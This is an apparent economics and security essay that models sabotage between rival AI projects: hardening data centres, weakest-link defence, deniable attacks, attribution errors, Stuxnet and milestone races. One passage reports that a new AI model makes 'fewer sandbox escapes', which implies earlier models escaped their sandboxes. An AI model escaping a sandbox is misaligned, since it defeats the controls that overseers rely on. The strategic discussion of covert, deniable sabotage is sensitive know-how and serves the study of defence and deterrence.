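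A government can reverse an export control by making another decision. In July 2025 Nvidia said the government had assured it that H20 licences would be granted. But Chinese regulators then discouraged companies from buying the chip, and any supply chain that China builds in response to a control will still exist after the control ends. Repairs in Russia were expected to take months, which suggests that a bombed data centre takes longer to restore, though its owner may recover much of the lost work from backups.

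The legal route is also slower. An export control would do almost nothing for a government that wanted to stop a particular training run next week, because chips already installed in China keep running and the disadvantage grows only as newer chips overtake them. Reports differ on when the November 2026 rule takes effect. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) gives 19 November, while Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) describes a delay of 90 days.

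## Adding defence: how much to spend on hardening

In the models so far, a victim can respond to sabotage only by changing its effort or sabotaging its rivals. A real project can also spend on hardening, for example by keeping backups, screening staff or putting a data centre underground. How much it should spend depends on what each side has at stake and on how many of the project's parts have to survive.

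### Defending one site

Suppose an attacker gains A if it knocks out a site, and the site's owner loses D. The attacker spends x, the owner spends y on defence, and the attack succeeds with probability x/(x + y), which is the ratio rule again. The payoffs are

- Attacker: A × x/(x + y) − x
- Owner: −D × x/(x + y) − y

As before, each side spends until another unit is only just worth its cost:

- Attacker: A × y/(x + y)² = 1
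- Owner: D × x/(x + y)² = 1

Dividing the first condition by the second gives x/y = A/D, so the attack succeeds with probability p = A/(A + D). The attacker spends A × p(1 − p) and the owner spends D × p(1 − p). With A = 100 and D = 300, the attack succeeds 25% of the time, the attacker spends 18.75 and the owner spends 56.25. The owner also expects to lose a quarter of 300, or 75, so its total expected cost is 131.25.

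A security budget is therefore a poor guide to how safe a site is. If the attacker's stake were 900 instead of 100, the owner would again spend 56.25, but the attack would succeed 75% of the time.

The wider contest determines the stakes, A and D. With n equal players, A equals D/(n − 1), so an attack succeeds with probability 1/n, or half the time when there are two players. Attacks are less likely to succeed if repair bills raise D or retaliation lowers A.

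These formulas assume that each side chooses its spending without seeing the other's. Kovenock and Roberson (2017), in *The Optimal Defense of Networks of Targets*, argue that this suits cases where defenders can conceal their resources or move them around at random. It suits fixed, visible defences such as concrete walls less well. If the attacker can see the defence first, the owner in the example should spend 100, which is just enough to make an attack not worth starting and is less than the 131.25 the owner would otherwise expect to lose. Complete protection of this kind is the owner's best choice whenever D is at least twice A.

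### When every part has to survive

Most projects depend on several parts. If a project needs all five of its parts, and each independently has a 90% chance of surviving, the project survives only 59% of the time (0.9⁵). For the project to have a 90% chance, each part needs about a 98% chance. Under the ratio rule, the owner must then outspend the attacker 47 to 1 on each part instead of 9 to 1, which means spending about five times as much if the attack is unchanged.

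*Asymmetric Conflict* (Clark and Konrad, 2007) models this situation, in which a defender has to win on every front and an attacker on only one. *The attack and defense of weakest-link networks* (Kovenock, Roberson and Sheremeta, 2018) proves that the model has a single equilibrium and gives both sides' spending in full. If D is at least (n − 1) × A, the defender protects all n parts equally and holds each with probability D/(A + D), the same as for a single site. If D is smaller, the defender sometimes spends nothing. The table applies the paper's formulas to stakes of 100 and 300.

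| Essential parts | Attack spending | Average defence spending | Chance that the project survives | Defender's total expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.8 | 56.3 | 75% | 131 |
| 2 | 28.1 | 84.4 | 56% | 216 |
| 3 | 31.6 | 94.9 | 42% | 268 |
| 4 | 31.6 | 94.9 | 32% | 300 |
| 5 | 24.6 | 73.7 | 25% | 300 |
| 10 | 11.6 | 34.9 | 12% | 300 |

With four or more parts, the defender is no better off on average than if it had lost the project. With five parts, it spends nothing a quarter of the time, and with ten, it spends nothing two thirds of the time. Clark and Konrad find that having enough fronts reduces the defender's payoff to zero even if it has an advantage on each of them.

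The result is similar if both sides have fixed budgets and no other use for the money, as they might in a short war. *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (Paarporn and Marden, 2026) shows that a defender with n weak points does as well as if it had one weak point and faced an attacker with n times the budget. A defender with a budget of 100, facing an attacker with 10, holds a single point 95% of the time but holds all five of five points only 75% of the time. It would need a budget of 500 to hold all five 95% of the time.

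Kovenock and colleagues also tested the theory on 96 students, who attacked or defended four targets. Under the ratio rule, an attacker should spread its spending over all four, because the first units spent on a target add the most to the chance of winning it. In just over half of the rounds, attackers hit one target or none. Attackers still won 51% of the time when their prize was low and 68% when it was high, compared with the predicted 52% and 74%. Those who concentrated on one target earned about as much as those who covered all four. Both sides spent 21% to 47% more than the theory predicts, so real defence costs could be higher than those in the table.

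### When one part can replace another

By contrast, a project that fails only when all five parts fall survives 99.999% of the time if each part has 90% protection, and 97% of the time if each has 50%. Backups work this way as long as their failures are independent. If a single software fault has a 5% chance of disabling every copy, adding copies cannot raise the chance of survival above 95%.

Real projects have both essential parts and parts that can replace one another. Kovenock and Roberson model a defender with any mixture of the two, assuming that whichever side commits more force to a part wins it for certain. They reduce the mixture to one number, exposure. Each essential part adds 1 to it, and each set of n parts that can replace one another adds 1/n. If exposure is greater than D/A, the defender's expected payoff is zero. If it is smaller, the defender's expected payoff is D − A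 × exposure and the attacker's is zero.

Suppose an AI project depends on a computing site, a power supply, a source of chips, its data, its model weights (the numbers that store what a model has learned) and its key staff. The stakes are again 100 and 300.

| Arrangement | Exposure | Attacker's expected payoff | Owner's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of everything | 6 | 50 | 0 |
| Data and weights each kept in ten places | 4.2 | 29 | 0 |
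| Also a second site, power supply and chip source | 2.7 | 0 | 30 |
| Also a trained substitute for every key employee | 2.2 | 0 | 80 |

The payoffs don't include the cost of the spares. Copying data is cheap, but a second computing site that can do the whole job may cost more than it saves. The first spare helps far more than later ones, since a second copy cuts exposure by 1/2 of its single-copy level and a tenth copy by only 1/90.

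In every equilibrium of this model, the attacker strikes at most one essential part or one set of substitutes, chosen at random. If it attacks a set, it has to hit every member. Kovenock and Roberson (2015) find the same pattern in networks that have to stay connected, where the attacker picks one smallest group of nodes whose loss would split the network. A single attack on a project therefore doesn't show that its other parts are safe.

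Extra copies make weights easier to steal, because a thief needs only one. Ten copies add 10 to exposure to theft but 0.1 to exposure to destruction. A project should therefore keep many copies of anything that would be useless to a rival, but only a few well-guarded copies of its weights.

### Where AI projects are exposed

Computing sites are the most visible targets. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) describes them as costly to conceal and often physically vulnerable. Disabling the cooling or power equipment can take a large cluster offline even if the chips are undamaged. When Iranian drones hit Amazon's sites in March, water from the fire-suppression systems caused further damage.

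Brookings lists reinforced construction, underground facilities, jamming and air defence as ways to harden a site. All are expensive, and they may not reliably stop a sustained swarm of cheap drones or protect the power infrastructure outside the fence. In the one-site formula, making attacks cheaper shifts the odds in the same way as raising A. If the attacker's unit cost halves, its chance of success rises from 25% to 40%, and the owner's defence spending rises from 56 to 72.

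In the strikes of 2026, redundancy worked for some owners and not for others. Copies elsewhere saved most of Amazon's customers, but Tangermann (2026) reported in *Iran Drone Strikes on Amazon Data Centers Are Permanently Deleting Customer Data* that others had lost data for good. Yandex had five large data centres, according to KSL. Ukrainian drones took out three Yandex sites in a week, and Martin's article for the Council on Foreign Relations describes severe disruption to email, payments and navigation across Russia. Having several sites doesn't help much if the remaining sites can't carry the full load, or if the attacker can hit most of them.

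Losses of computing power are rarely all-or-nothing, however. Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones strike largest data center in Russia* reports that a strike knocked several parts of a 63-megawatt campus in Kaluga offline. A project that loses a third of its chips can usually carry on more slowly, so it makes more sense to model the loss as a cut in output. The all-or-nothing models fit better where a single training run needs the whole cluster, or where every building shares one grid connection.

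Chip supply determines how long every other loss lasts, though losing it doesn't stop work at once. A developer that can replace damaged chips in a month has a much lower D than one that can't replace them at all. Holding spare chips is therefore a form of hardening, but an expensive one, because the chips lose value in storage.

Staff and suppliers can let an attacker in without any damage to the building. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, proposes minimum standards for site access, staff screening and checks on incoming hardware, and urges AI companies renting shared space to find out who their neighbours are. These measures would make entry harder but not impossible. They also slow down ordinary work, and security budgets don't include that loss.

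In *Networked Multi-Resource Defense Capabilities in a General Lotto Game* (2026), the attacker wins if the defence falls short against any one type of attack, so each type adds another way for the defence to fail. A site with excellent air defence, for example, is still vulnerable if it screens its staff carelessly.

A data centre's location may matter as much to its security as its construction. Brookings points out that no agreement with a host country can guarantee a data centre's physical safety. The planned Stargate campus in the United Arab Emirates, which Iran has threatened by name, is reportedly under review, and insurance in the region has become more expensive. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* says improving security is especially important now because companies are building so quickly. Choosing a safer site or separating the power supplies costs much less before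 construction than after it.

### Does AI help attackers or defenders?

Models that can find flaws in software are useful to both attackers and defenders. The opinion article *Mythos enters the chat* (Watkins, 2026) argues that AI makes attacks faster, smarter and cheaper. The best evidence that these models help defenders comes from Project Glasswing, which uses Anthropic's Claude Mythos models to find flaws so that the software's owners can fix them. The project had verified at least 129,000 flaws by October, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2, released in November, is even better at finding them.

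If AI makes attack and defence cheaper by the same proportion, the odds and the sums spent stay the same in the models above. Otherwise, the odds shift towards the side whose costs fall by the larger proportion. With five essential parts and stakes of 100 and 300, the project survives 25% of the time. Halving the cost of defence alone raises this to 46%, and halving the cost of attack alone lowers it to 12%.

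For software, how much to spend on hardening depends heavily on how many flaws the defender can fix. Suppose a system has 100 serious flaws, any one of which would let an attacker in. The defender fixes 90, and the attacker has a 10% chance of finding each of the other ten. The system stays secure 35% of the time. If AI raises the attacker's chance of finding each flaw to 50% and the defender still fixes only 90, the system stays secure 0.1% of the time. If the defender uses the same tools to fix 99, it stays secure half the time, which is better than before either side had AI.

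The Glasswing figure counts verified flaws, which remain dangerous until someone repairs them on every machine that matters. Still, the project gives defenders a head start, because Anthropic offers the strongest cyber capabilities to vetted organisations first. That probably favours well-funded developers that have access to the models and employ engineers who can apply repairs quickly. A developer in a country that Anthropic won't serve may face better attacks without getting the better defence, so a modeller should set these costs separately for each player. The head start will shrink as other companies' models catch up.

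### What a model without hardening gets wrong

Hardening can be added to the two-player model in which sabotage divides the rival's output. Suppose that h units of hardening divide the effectiveness of sabotage by 1 + h, so that a player's output becomes

yᵢ = eᵢ^a / (1 + θsⱼ/(1 + hᵢ))^b

The next table gives illustrative solutions for a prize of 100, with a = 0.5 and b = c = θ = 1. Each player's effort is 12.5 in every row.

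| Unit cost of hardening | Sabotage spending | Hardening spending | Output remaining after sabotage | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardening impossible | 24 | 0 | 4% | 13.5 |
| 2 | 16.7 | 14.7 | 33% | 6.2 |
| 1 | 12.5 | 11.5 | 50% | 13.5 |
| 0.5 | 8.3 | 7.8 | 67% | 21.3 |

When hardening costs the same as sabotage, it raises output more than twelvefold but leaves the players exactly as well off as they would be without it. Each unit of hardening replaces one unit of sabotage, so total spending stays the same. If hardening costs twice as much as sabotage, both players would be better off if neither could harden. Neither can stop hardening alone, though, because the other would gain a large advantage.

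A model without hardening therefore exaggerates the damage that sabotage does to output. It can also understate the players' losses, because defence uses up money and engineers' time even when no one attacks. In the earlier example with visible defences, the owner spends 100 and no attack takes place, so counting attacks would put the harm from sabotage at zero.

Some spending on hardening only shifts attacks to other targets. Kovenock and Roberson describe a model by Acemoglu and colleagues in which each member of a network chooses its own security, and they collectively overspend. An AI project that hardens itself may likewise divert some attacks to its rivals. Hardening could also weaken any deterrence that depends on the threat of successful sabotage.

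Leaving out hardening can also distort estimates of θ. In the row where hardening costs 1, 12.5 units of sabotage cut output by half. An observer who didn't know about the hardening would estimate θ at 0.08, when it is really 1. Using that estimate, they would predict that the same 12.5 units would halve the output of a new project with no defences, when they would actually destroy 93% of it.

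## Adding secrecy: detection, attribution and deniable attacks

The cost of sabotage, c, includes any punishment the saboteur expects. A victim can punish only if it notices the damage, recognises it as deliberate and traces it to the right rival. An attacker that prevents any one of these steps escapes punishment, which lowers c.

### Adding an expected penalty

Suppose each unit of sabotage carries a chance q of a punishment F. The full price of a unit is then c + qF, and each of two equal players chooses

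s = bV/(4(c + qF)) − 1/θ

The table applies this to the earlier example, with a prize of 100, a = 0.5 and b = c = θ = 1.

| Expected penalty per unit | Units of sabotage | Output remaining | Penalties each player expects to pay | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 4% | 0 | 13.5 |
| 1 | 11.5 | 8% | 11.5 | 14.5 |
| 4 | 4 | 20% | 16 | 17.5 |
| 9 | 1.5 | 40% | 13.5 | 22.5 |
| 24 | 0 | 100% | 0 | 37.5 |

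A penalty of 4 cuts sabotage from 24 to 4, and a penalty of 24 ends it. Both players gain from the penalty even though they pay it. Each still wins half the time, and their total spending on sabotage, including penalties, falls from 24 to 20 with the smaller penalty and to zero with the larger one.

This works only if the penalty grows with the amount of sabotage. A flat expected penalty of 10, the same for one unit as for 24, would leave sabotage at 24 and reduce each player's payoff by 10. To stop two players from starting sabotage, a flat penalty would have to exceed about 35, the gain from being the only saboteur.

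### Monitoring and punishment by a regulator

Minchuk, Keren and Hadad (2018), in *Sabotaging in contests with monitoring efforts*, model a regulator who decides how closely to monitor each contestant. The contestants then choose how much to sabotage, and after that how much productive effort to make. Monitoring can benefit the contestants as well as the regulator, as the penalty does in the table. In his later model with two forms of sabotage, Minchuk concludes that a regulator should monitor only the form that raises a rival's marginal cost, because the other doesn't affect productive effort. A regulator who also cared about spoiled work would have reason to monitor both.

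*Does joint liability reduce cheating in contests with agency problems?* (Wu and Bayer, 2025) studies cheating that makes a contestant's effort more effective. Random audits catch some cheats, who pay a fine. Under the ratio rule, doubling one's own output has the same effect on the odds as halving the rival's, so the model also describes a single act of sabotage.

In a version with one decision-maker on each side, a prize of 100 and cheating that doubles effectiveness, an honest player facing an honest rival expects a payoff of 25. Cheating alone raises this to 44.4, a gain of 19.4. Against a rival that cheats, cheating gains only 13.9. Both players therefore stay honest if the expected fine is above 19.4, and both cheat if it is below 13.9. If audits catch one cheat in ten, the fine has to exceed 194 to keep both players honest. That is almost twice the prize, so confiscating the winnings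 wouldn't be enough.

Wu and Bayer's full model adds a manager who shares the prize and can push the contestant to cheat. Making the manager pay part of the fine reduces cheating when fines are high. Their theory predicts that it can increase cheating when fines are low, but this didn't happen in their laboratory experiment, even after they added two treatments with even lower fines. How liability is divided also matters for AI projects, because punishing a hired hacker may do little to restrain the executive or official who gave the order.

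In other models, the same amount of monitoring can be made to deter more cheating. Wu and Bayer report Gilpatric's finding that auditing either everyone or no one deters cheating better than auditing contestants independently. Curry and Mongrain find that giving a caught cheat's prize to another contestant reduces the monitoring needed. Chowdhury and Gürtler explain that, under this rule, a contestant who cheats risks missing out on a prize forfeited by a rival.

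Some people don't sabotage even when nobody is monitoring them. Klunover notes that only about half the participants in the experiment by Charness and colleagues chose sabotage when they could, although it was the equilibrium strategy. In an example from his elimination tournament, with a prize of 80, the two players who never sabotage together win 53.4% of the time. They avoid the cost of sabotage in the final without reducing their chances of winning it, so they have more to gain from reaching it. Klunover returned to the subject of punishment in *Punishment for sabotage in dynamic tournaments* (2023).

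States have no regulator with comparable powers, so the victim usually has to impose the penalty. Chowdhury and Gürtler report that the threat of retaliation deters sabotage in laboratory contests, but only if players can learn who sabotaged them and will meet again. In an experiment by Bolle and colleagues, players could also retaliate against retaliation, and the damage could escalate.

### From damage to a named culprit

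Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020), in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, model a defender who receives an unreliable signal of whether an attack took place and who was behind it. The defender can make three kinds of mistake:

- Detection failure: it misses a real attack.
- False alarm: it perceives an attack when there was none.
- Misidentification: it blames the wrong attacker.

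In 2018 the Democratic National Committee mistook a simulated attack on its voter database for a real Russian one and reported it to the FBI. The Michigan Democratic Party had hired hackers to run the simulation. With Titan Rain, a campaign of intrusions against the United States, the doubt was about who was responsible. Experts suspected the Chinese government, but Kellogg Insight's *How Governments Can Better Defend Themselves Against Cyberattacks* points out that the attackers could have been rogue Chinese civilians or another country posing as China.

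A single detection probability is easy to set too high, because it is the product of the chances that a project notices the damage, then recognises it as sabotage, then identifies the right culprit. If those chances are 90%, 50% and 40%, only 18% of attacks are traced to the attacker. An expected penalty of 4 per unit would then require a punishment of about 22 per unit.

### How much one clue proves

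Recognising sabotage may be the hardest step for an AI developer, since training runs also fail by accident. Suppose sabotage causes 2% of failed runs, and investigators look for a sign that appears in half of sabotaged runs and 5% of accidental failures. Among 1,000 failed runs, the sign would appear in 10 of the 20 sabotaged runs and 49 of the 980 accidental failures. The chance that a run with the sign was sabotaged is therefore 10/59, or about 17%, even though the sign is ten times as likely after sabotage as after an accident.

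A second sign of the same strength would raise the chance of sabotage to 67% and a third to 95%, provided the signs are independent. Three odd log entries that could all come from one software bug count as a single sign. If sabotage caused 10% of failures instead of 2%, the first sign alone would put the chance at 53%.

How sure the victim must be before retaliating depends on how much harm a mistake would do. If the victim gains 25 by punishing the guilty rival and loses 75 by punishing an innocent one, it should retaliate only if it is at least 75% sure of the culprit. Suppose three independent signs make it 95% sure that sabotage happened, but it sees only a 60% chance that its main suspect was behind any sabotage. It is then only 57% sure that the suspect is guilty (95% of 60%), so it shouldn't retaliate.

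### When better detection backfires

In the model by Baliga and colleagues, an attacker compares its chance of facing retaliation if it attacks with its chance if it doesn't. If those chances are 60% and 20%, attacking raises the risk by 40 percentage points, so q in the penalty formula should be 0.4. A state that expects to be blamed for every accident therefore has less to lose by attacking.

The same reasoning applies to the standard of proof. *Collective deterrence as a classification problem* (2026) examines how a coalition's voting rule for retaliation balances credible deterrence against the risk of escalation. It finds that a four-member coalition that needs two votes retaliates after about 92% of real attacks, averaged over most of the cases it considers.

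Suppose each of four members independently votes to retaliate 80% of the time after an attack and 20% of the time after an accident. Requiring two votes gives a retaliation rate of 97% after an attack and 18% after an accident. Requiring three gives 82% and 3%. The difference is 79 percentage points under either rule, so both deter equally well, but requiring three votes leads to retaliation after far fewer accidents.

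Baliga and colleagues find that reducing false alarms and detecting more attacks that are easy to attribute always strengthen deterrence, but detecting more attacks that are hard to attribute can weaken it. In their hypothetical example, Iran faces Israel and Saudi Arabia and retaliates only when it is at least 75% sure who attacked. At first, Iran misses a third of Israeli attacks, but any attack that looks Saudi is Saudi. Israel attacks at 80% of its opportunities and Saudi Arabia at 50%.

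Iran then becomes able to detect every Israeli attack, but the attacks it used to miss look Saudi. It can no longer be sure that Saudi Arabia is behind the attacks that look Saudi, so it stops retaliating against them. Saudi Arabia becomes more aggressive as a result. Some of its attacks look Israeli, so Iran becomes less sure about attacks that look Israeli too. In the new equilibrium, Iran never retaliates, and both rivals attack whenever they can.

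Better evidence can also raise the standard that later evidence has to meet. In another example, the United States retaliates against some attacks that seem to come from North Korean servers, and North Korea attacks 25% of the time. American investigators then discover code that only North Korea uses, but they find it in just a quarter of its attacks. An attack without the code now looks less likely to be North Korean. With the new clue, North Korea attacks 33% of the time.

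When a target has several rivals, its suspicion of one makes it easier for the others to attack without being blamed. Wolitzky told MIT News that if the United States always blamed Russia and China first, North Korea and Iran could attack with impunity. Attackers may also try to direct suspicion at someone else. American authorities say Russian military intelligence used North Korean internet addresses when it attacked the 2018 Winter Olympics.

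In a race between AI projects, the second-placed project often gains most from weakening the leader, so it is the natural suspect when the leader is sabotaged. If the leader always blamed it, sabotage would be less risky for the projects in third and fourth place.

### Stuxnet

Stuxnet, a computer worm that most analysts attribute to the United States and Israel, is the best-known case of sabotage that its victim mistook for something else. It caused centrifuges at Iran's Natanz uranium enrichment plant to malfunction over more than a year. According to Baliga and colleagues, the Iranians blamed faulty parts, incompetent engineering or sabotage by their own people. European security researchers eventually discovered the worm because it had infected computers worldwide, although it did damage only under conditions specific to Natanz.

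The strategy did damage more slowly so that it could continue for longer. A project that loses 20% of its output for 15 months loses three months of work. An open attack would have to stop all work for three months to do as much damage, and the victim could start repairing, hardening and planning retaliation on the first day. A victim that blames its suppliers has no reason to harden itself against sabotage, so the same amount of sabotage does far more damage. It may also spend money replacing parts that work.

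Experts still disagree about how much Stuxnet delayed Iran's nuclear programme. The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, estimated in 2010 that Stuxnet might have destroyed about 1,000 of the roughly 9,000 centrifuges at Natanz. David Sanger reported in The New York Times in 2012 that internal American estimates put the delay at 18 months to two years, but that some experts were sceptical. Ivanka Barzashka wrote in the RUSI Journal in 2013 that the evidence of damage was inconclusive and that the attack might even have benefited Iran on balance.

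The worm's effect is hard to measure, partly because centrifuges also break for ordinary reasons and nobody can observe how many would have failed without it. This uncertainty also protected the attackers. A modeller who derived θ from the two-year estimate alone would probably be overconfident about what covert sabotage can do to an AI project.

### Why deniability weakens deterrence

Secrecy helps a state delay a rival but hinders deterrence, which requires the rival to connect the damage with the conduct that provoked it. As long as Iran's managers blamed bad parts, the obvious response was to buy better ones rather than scale back the programme.

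Suppose a state gets 100 if it continues a project undisturbed, 20 if it continues and a rival sabotages the project, and 50 if it holds back. It should hold back only if it thinks the chance of sabotage is above 62.5%. If its past failures suggest a chance of 17%, continuing is worth about 86, so it continues.

The target may not need to trace each attack if it believes that its rival has the means to attack and a policy of using them. *Cyber Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution and Unverifiable Signaling* (Welburn, Grana and Schwindt, 2022) finds that, in a related setting, a defender who can't attribute attacks reliably can sometimes deter them by signalling its ability to retaliate.

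But a deterrent threat also includes a promise to leave the target alone if it complies. A state that complies and still suffers accidents may conclude that the sabotage never stopped, and a rival known for deniable methods would find it hard to prove that it had.

A saboteur could solve this by privately claiming responsibility, but that would invite retaliation and help the victim find the weakness. The victim might also suspect a bluff, since anyone can claim credit for an accident. The covert sabotage in *Superintelligence Strategy* is therefore better suited to delaying a project than to deterring one, unless the saboteur is willing to give up much of its secrecy.

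### Retaliating against an accident

In 1998, as the United States prepared for possible military action against Iraq, hackers broke into American military networks through computers in Abu Dhabi. Defense Department investigators, who called the case Solar Sunrise, first blamed Iraq, and the United States sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi. The hackers turned out to be three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

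An AI developer's government could make the same mistake. If it retaliated whenever the sign in the earlier example appeared, it would respond to 59 of every 1,000 failed runs, and 49 of those responses would follow accidents. A wrongly attacked rival might respond with real sabotage. Sabotage would then cause a larger share of failures, so the same ambiguous sign would justify more suspicion the next time it appeared. Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, in *The Case for a Cyber Deterrence Plan that Works*, warn that answering every cyberattack forcefully risks hitting the wrong party and escalating the conflict. They recommend retaliating aggressively only when the information is good enough.

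Waiting for a pattern of failures reduces these mistakes but lets saboteurs do more before anyone responds. *Looking for Bidding Teammates* (2026) analyses this trade-off among academic reviewers who secretly agree to bid for each other's papers. A partner who stops bidding just looks unlucky, so the others can end the arrangement only after a run of bad luck.

Two AI projects that had agreed not to sabotage each other would face the same problem. If 20% of training runs fail by accident, three failures in a row happen by chance less than 1% of the time. If half fail by accident, reaching the same confidence takes seven failures in a row, so a saboteur could ruin six runs without consequences. If avoiding false alarms requires a longer wait than deterrence allows, no rule of this kind works.

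### Signs that a model assumes too much detection

If a model predicts no sabotage only because victims almost always find the culprit, it probably assumes too high a chance of detection. Suppose the punishment is 30 per unit of sabotage. With an 80% chance of detection, the expected penalty is 24 per unit, and sabotage stops. With the 18% chance calculated above, the expected penalty is only 5.4, and each player chooses 2.9 units of sabotage, which destroys 74% of its rival's output.

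Balafoutas and colleagues note that sabotage is usually hidden, so its extent is hard to assess. A short list of detected cases therefore doesn't show that sabotage is rare. If outsiders or defectors, rather than victims, discovered most of the known cases, as outsiders discovered Stuxnet, victims are probably missing many more.

Comparing independent lists of attacks from victims and outsiders gives a rough estimate of the share that victims detect. If outsiders find ten attacks and the victims had already found four of those, the victims detect about 40%. The estimate will be too high if both groups mainly find the crudest attacks.

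A developer can also test its own detection by planting harmless faults and counting how many its staff find and correctly identify as deliberate. If they identify 6 out of 20, a model that sets the developer's chance of recognising sabotage at 90% is wrong about that developer, and the chance may be lower than 30% against a skilled attacker.

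## Adding time: milestones, leads and catching up

In most of the contests described so far, each player chooses once and then somebody wins. AI projects compete over years, and each can see roughly who is ahead before deciding again whether to build or sabotage. Economists model this kind of competition as a milestone race, in which the first player to complete a set number of steps wins. For an AI project, the steps might be obtaining enough chips, training a model that can do an engineer's work, and using that model to automate research.

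### Counting the steps that remain

Suppose each next step is equally likely to fall to either player. If a player needs m more steps and its rival needs n, its chance of winning is

W(m, n) = ½ × W(m − 1, n) + ½ × W(m, n − 1)

where W is 1 for a player that has finished and 0 for one whose rival has finished. Working backwards from the finish gives the following chances.

| Steps the player needs | Rival needs 1 | Rival needs 2 | Rival needs 3 | Rival needs 4 |
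|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 75% | 87.5% | 93.8% |
| 2 | 25% | 50% | 68.8% | 81.3% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 31.3% | 50% | 65.6% |
| 4 | 6.3% | 18.8% | 34.4% | 50% |

If the player gets one extra move, it can either complete a step or set its rival back by one. Completing a step moves the player up one row in the table, and sabotage moves it one column to the right.

| Player's steps against rival's | Chance now | Gain from advancing | Gain from sabotage |
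|---|---|---|---|
| 4 against 1 | 1/16 | 1/16 | 1/8 |
| 3 against 1 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 3/16 |
| 2 against 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 2 against 2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 3/16 |
| 1 against 2 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/8 |

Advancing and sabotage each change the gap by one step, but advancing shortens the race and sabotage lengthens it. A player that will still be behind after its move wants a longer race, which gives its luck more time to change, while a player that will be ahead wants the race to end soon. Players two or more steps behind therefore prefer sabotage, and leaders prefer to advance. A player exactly one step behind is indifferent because either move ties the race.

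A player can prefer sabotage to building and still have little reason to attack. With a prize of 100, setting the leader back one milestone is worth 25 to a challenger who has two milestones left when the leader has one, but only 12.5 to a challenger who has four left. An attack that cost 20 would be worthwhile only for the closer challenger.

### When a laggard should build instead

Differences in cost can reverse these preferences. At 3 against 1, sabotage is worth 18.75 and advancing is worth 12.5, so a player that can make only one move should advance if sabotage costs at least 6.25 more. A leader at 1 against 2 prefers to advance when the costs are equal, and would choose sabotage only if it cost at least 12.5 less.

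The table also assumes that the rival loses a completed step and has to repeat it at the normal speed. Suppose instead that sabotage only stops the rival's work for a while, and that each side completes a step every six months on average. At 3 against 1, a one-month stoppage raises the laggard's chance of winning from 12.5% to 14.8%, a three-month stoppage to 20.4%, and a six-month stoppage to 31.0%. If the laggard instead completed a step, its chance would rise to 25%, so a stoppage has to last more than four months to help it as much.

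Even when sabotage destroys a step, the victim may repeat it faster because its engineers already know how. If the second attempt takes half as long, sabotage raises the laggard's chance of winning only to 21.3%, and building is again a better choice than sabotage. A project with good backups would recover even faster.

A project that has fallen two steps behind is also likely to be slower than the leader, so a longer race helps it less. If it wins each step only a third of the time, and needs three steps when the leader needs one, its chance of winning is 3.7%. Either building or sabotage raises that to 11.1%. If it is slower still, it should build rather than sabotage. The usual picture of a desperate laggard turning to sabotage therefore fits a project that started late but could keep pace with the leader, and whose attack would do lasting damage.

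### Laggards who give up

So far, the odds on each step have been fixed. In a real race they depend on how hard each side works, and a player with little hope may stop trying. Christopher Harris and John Vickers showed this in the 1980s with models of two firms racing towards a finishing line. In their 1985 model, a firm that falls far enough behind gives up at once, even though it could still catch up, and the leader continues as if it had no rival.

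A milder version appears if each step is a separate Tullock contest. With a prize of 100, two players who each need one step put in effort worth 25 and expect to gain 25. If one player needs two steps and the other needs one, the trailing player can gain only a place in that level race, which is worth 25. The leader has 75 at stake, the difference between winning outright (100) and being drawn level (25), so it puts in three times as much effort.

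| Laggard's steps against leader's | Laggard's effort on the next step | Leader's effort on the next step | Laggard's chance of winning the race |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 against 1 | 25 | 25 | 50% |
| 2 against 1 | 4.7 | 14.1 | 12.5% |
| 3 against 1 | 0.07 | 1.4 | 0.6% |
| 3 against 2 | 2.7 | 11.9 | 9.7% |

At 3 against 1, the laggard has almost stopped working and the leader can relax. Setting the leader back one step raises their combined effort on the next step from about 1.5 to 14.6, and the laggard's chance of winning from 0.6% to 9.7%. But if the laggard completed a step instead, its chance would rise to 12.5%, so it no longer prefers sabotage to building.

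The attack also hurts the leader far more than it helps the laggard. The leader's expected payoff drops from 97.1 to 70.5, while the laggard's rises by only 0.6, because a longer race means more spending for a player that will probably lose anyway. The leader would have reason to spend over 40 times as much to prevent the attack as the laggard would to carry it out. A distant rival that cares only about the prize is dangerous mainly if attacks cost it almost nothing. A rival that fears the leader's victory, as a rival state might, has a further reason to attack that is not included in these payoffs.

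Experiments suggest that discouragement depends on how prizes are arranged. Klein and Schmutzler (2021), in *Incentives and Motivation in Dynamic Contests*, compared repeated small prizes with one large prize that took past performance into account. Under the single prize, falling behind intimidated laggards. Under repeated prizes, laggards worked harder than leaders who had made the same effort in the first period, which they call a revenge effect. AI developers that fall behind may therefore work harder if each generation of models earns a separate reward, but would be more likely to give up if they believed there was one decisive prize.

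### Why a small lead can be worse than none

With three or more players, getting ahead has another disadvantage, because the others can all sabotage the leader. Gürtler and Münster model this in *Sabotage in dynamic tournaments* (2010). Three players compete over two rounds for a single prize. In each round, a player can work, which moves it forward one step, and can also sabotage one rival, which moves that rival back a step. Only sabotage directly reduces the player's own payoff. Everyone sees the positions between rounds, and whoever is ahead at the end wins, with ties broken at random.

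In the final round every player works, and the trailing players also attack the leader if they can still catch up. The next table gives each player's chance of winning when two players are tied behind one leader.

| Lead before the final round | Leader's chance | Each rival's chance |
|---|---|---|
| None, all three level | 33% | 33% |
| 1 step | 0% | 50% |
| 2 steps | 50% | 25% |
| 3 steps or more | 100% | 0% |

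A player one step ahead is certain to lose, because two attacks cancel both its lead and its work in the final round. Being slightly behind can be an advantage. If two players share the lead and the third is one step back, the leaders attack each other, while the third attacks one of them and wins half the time.

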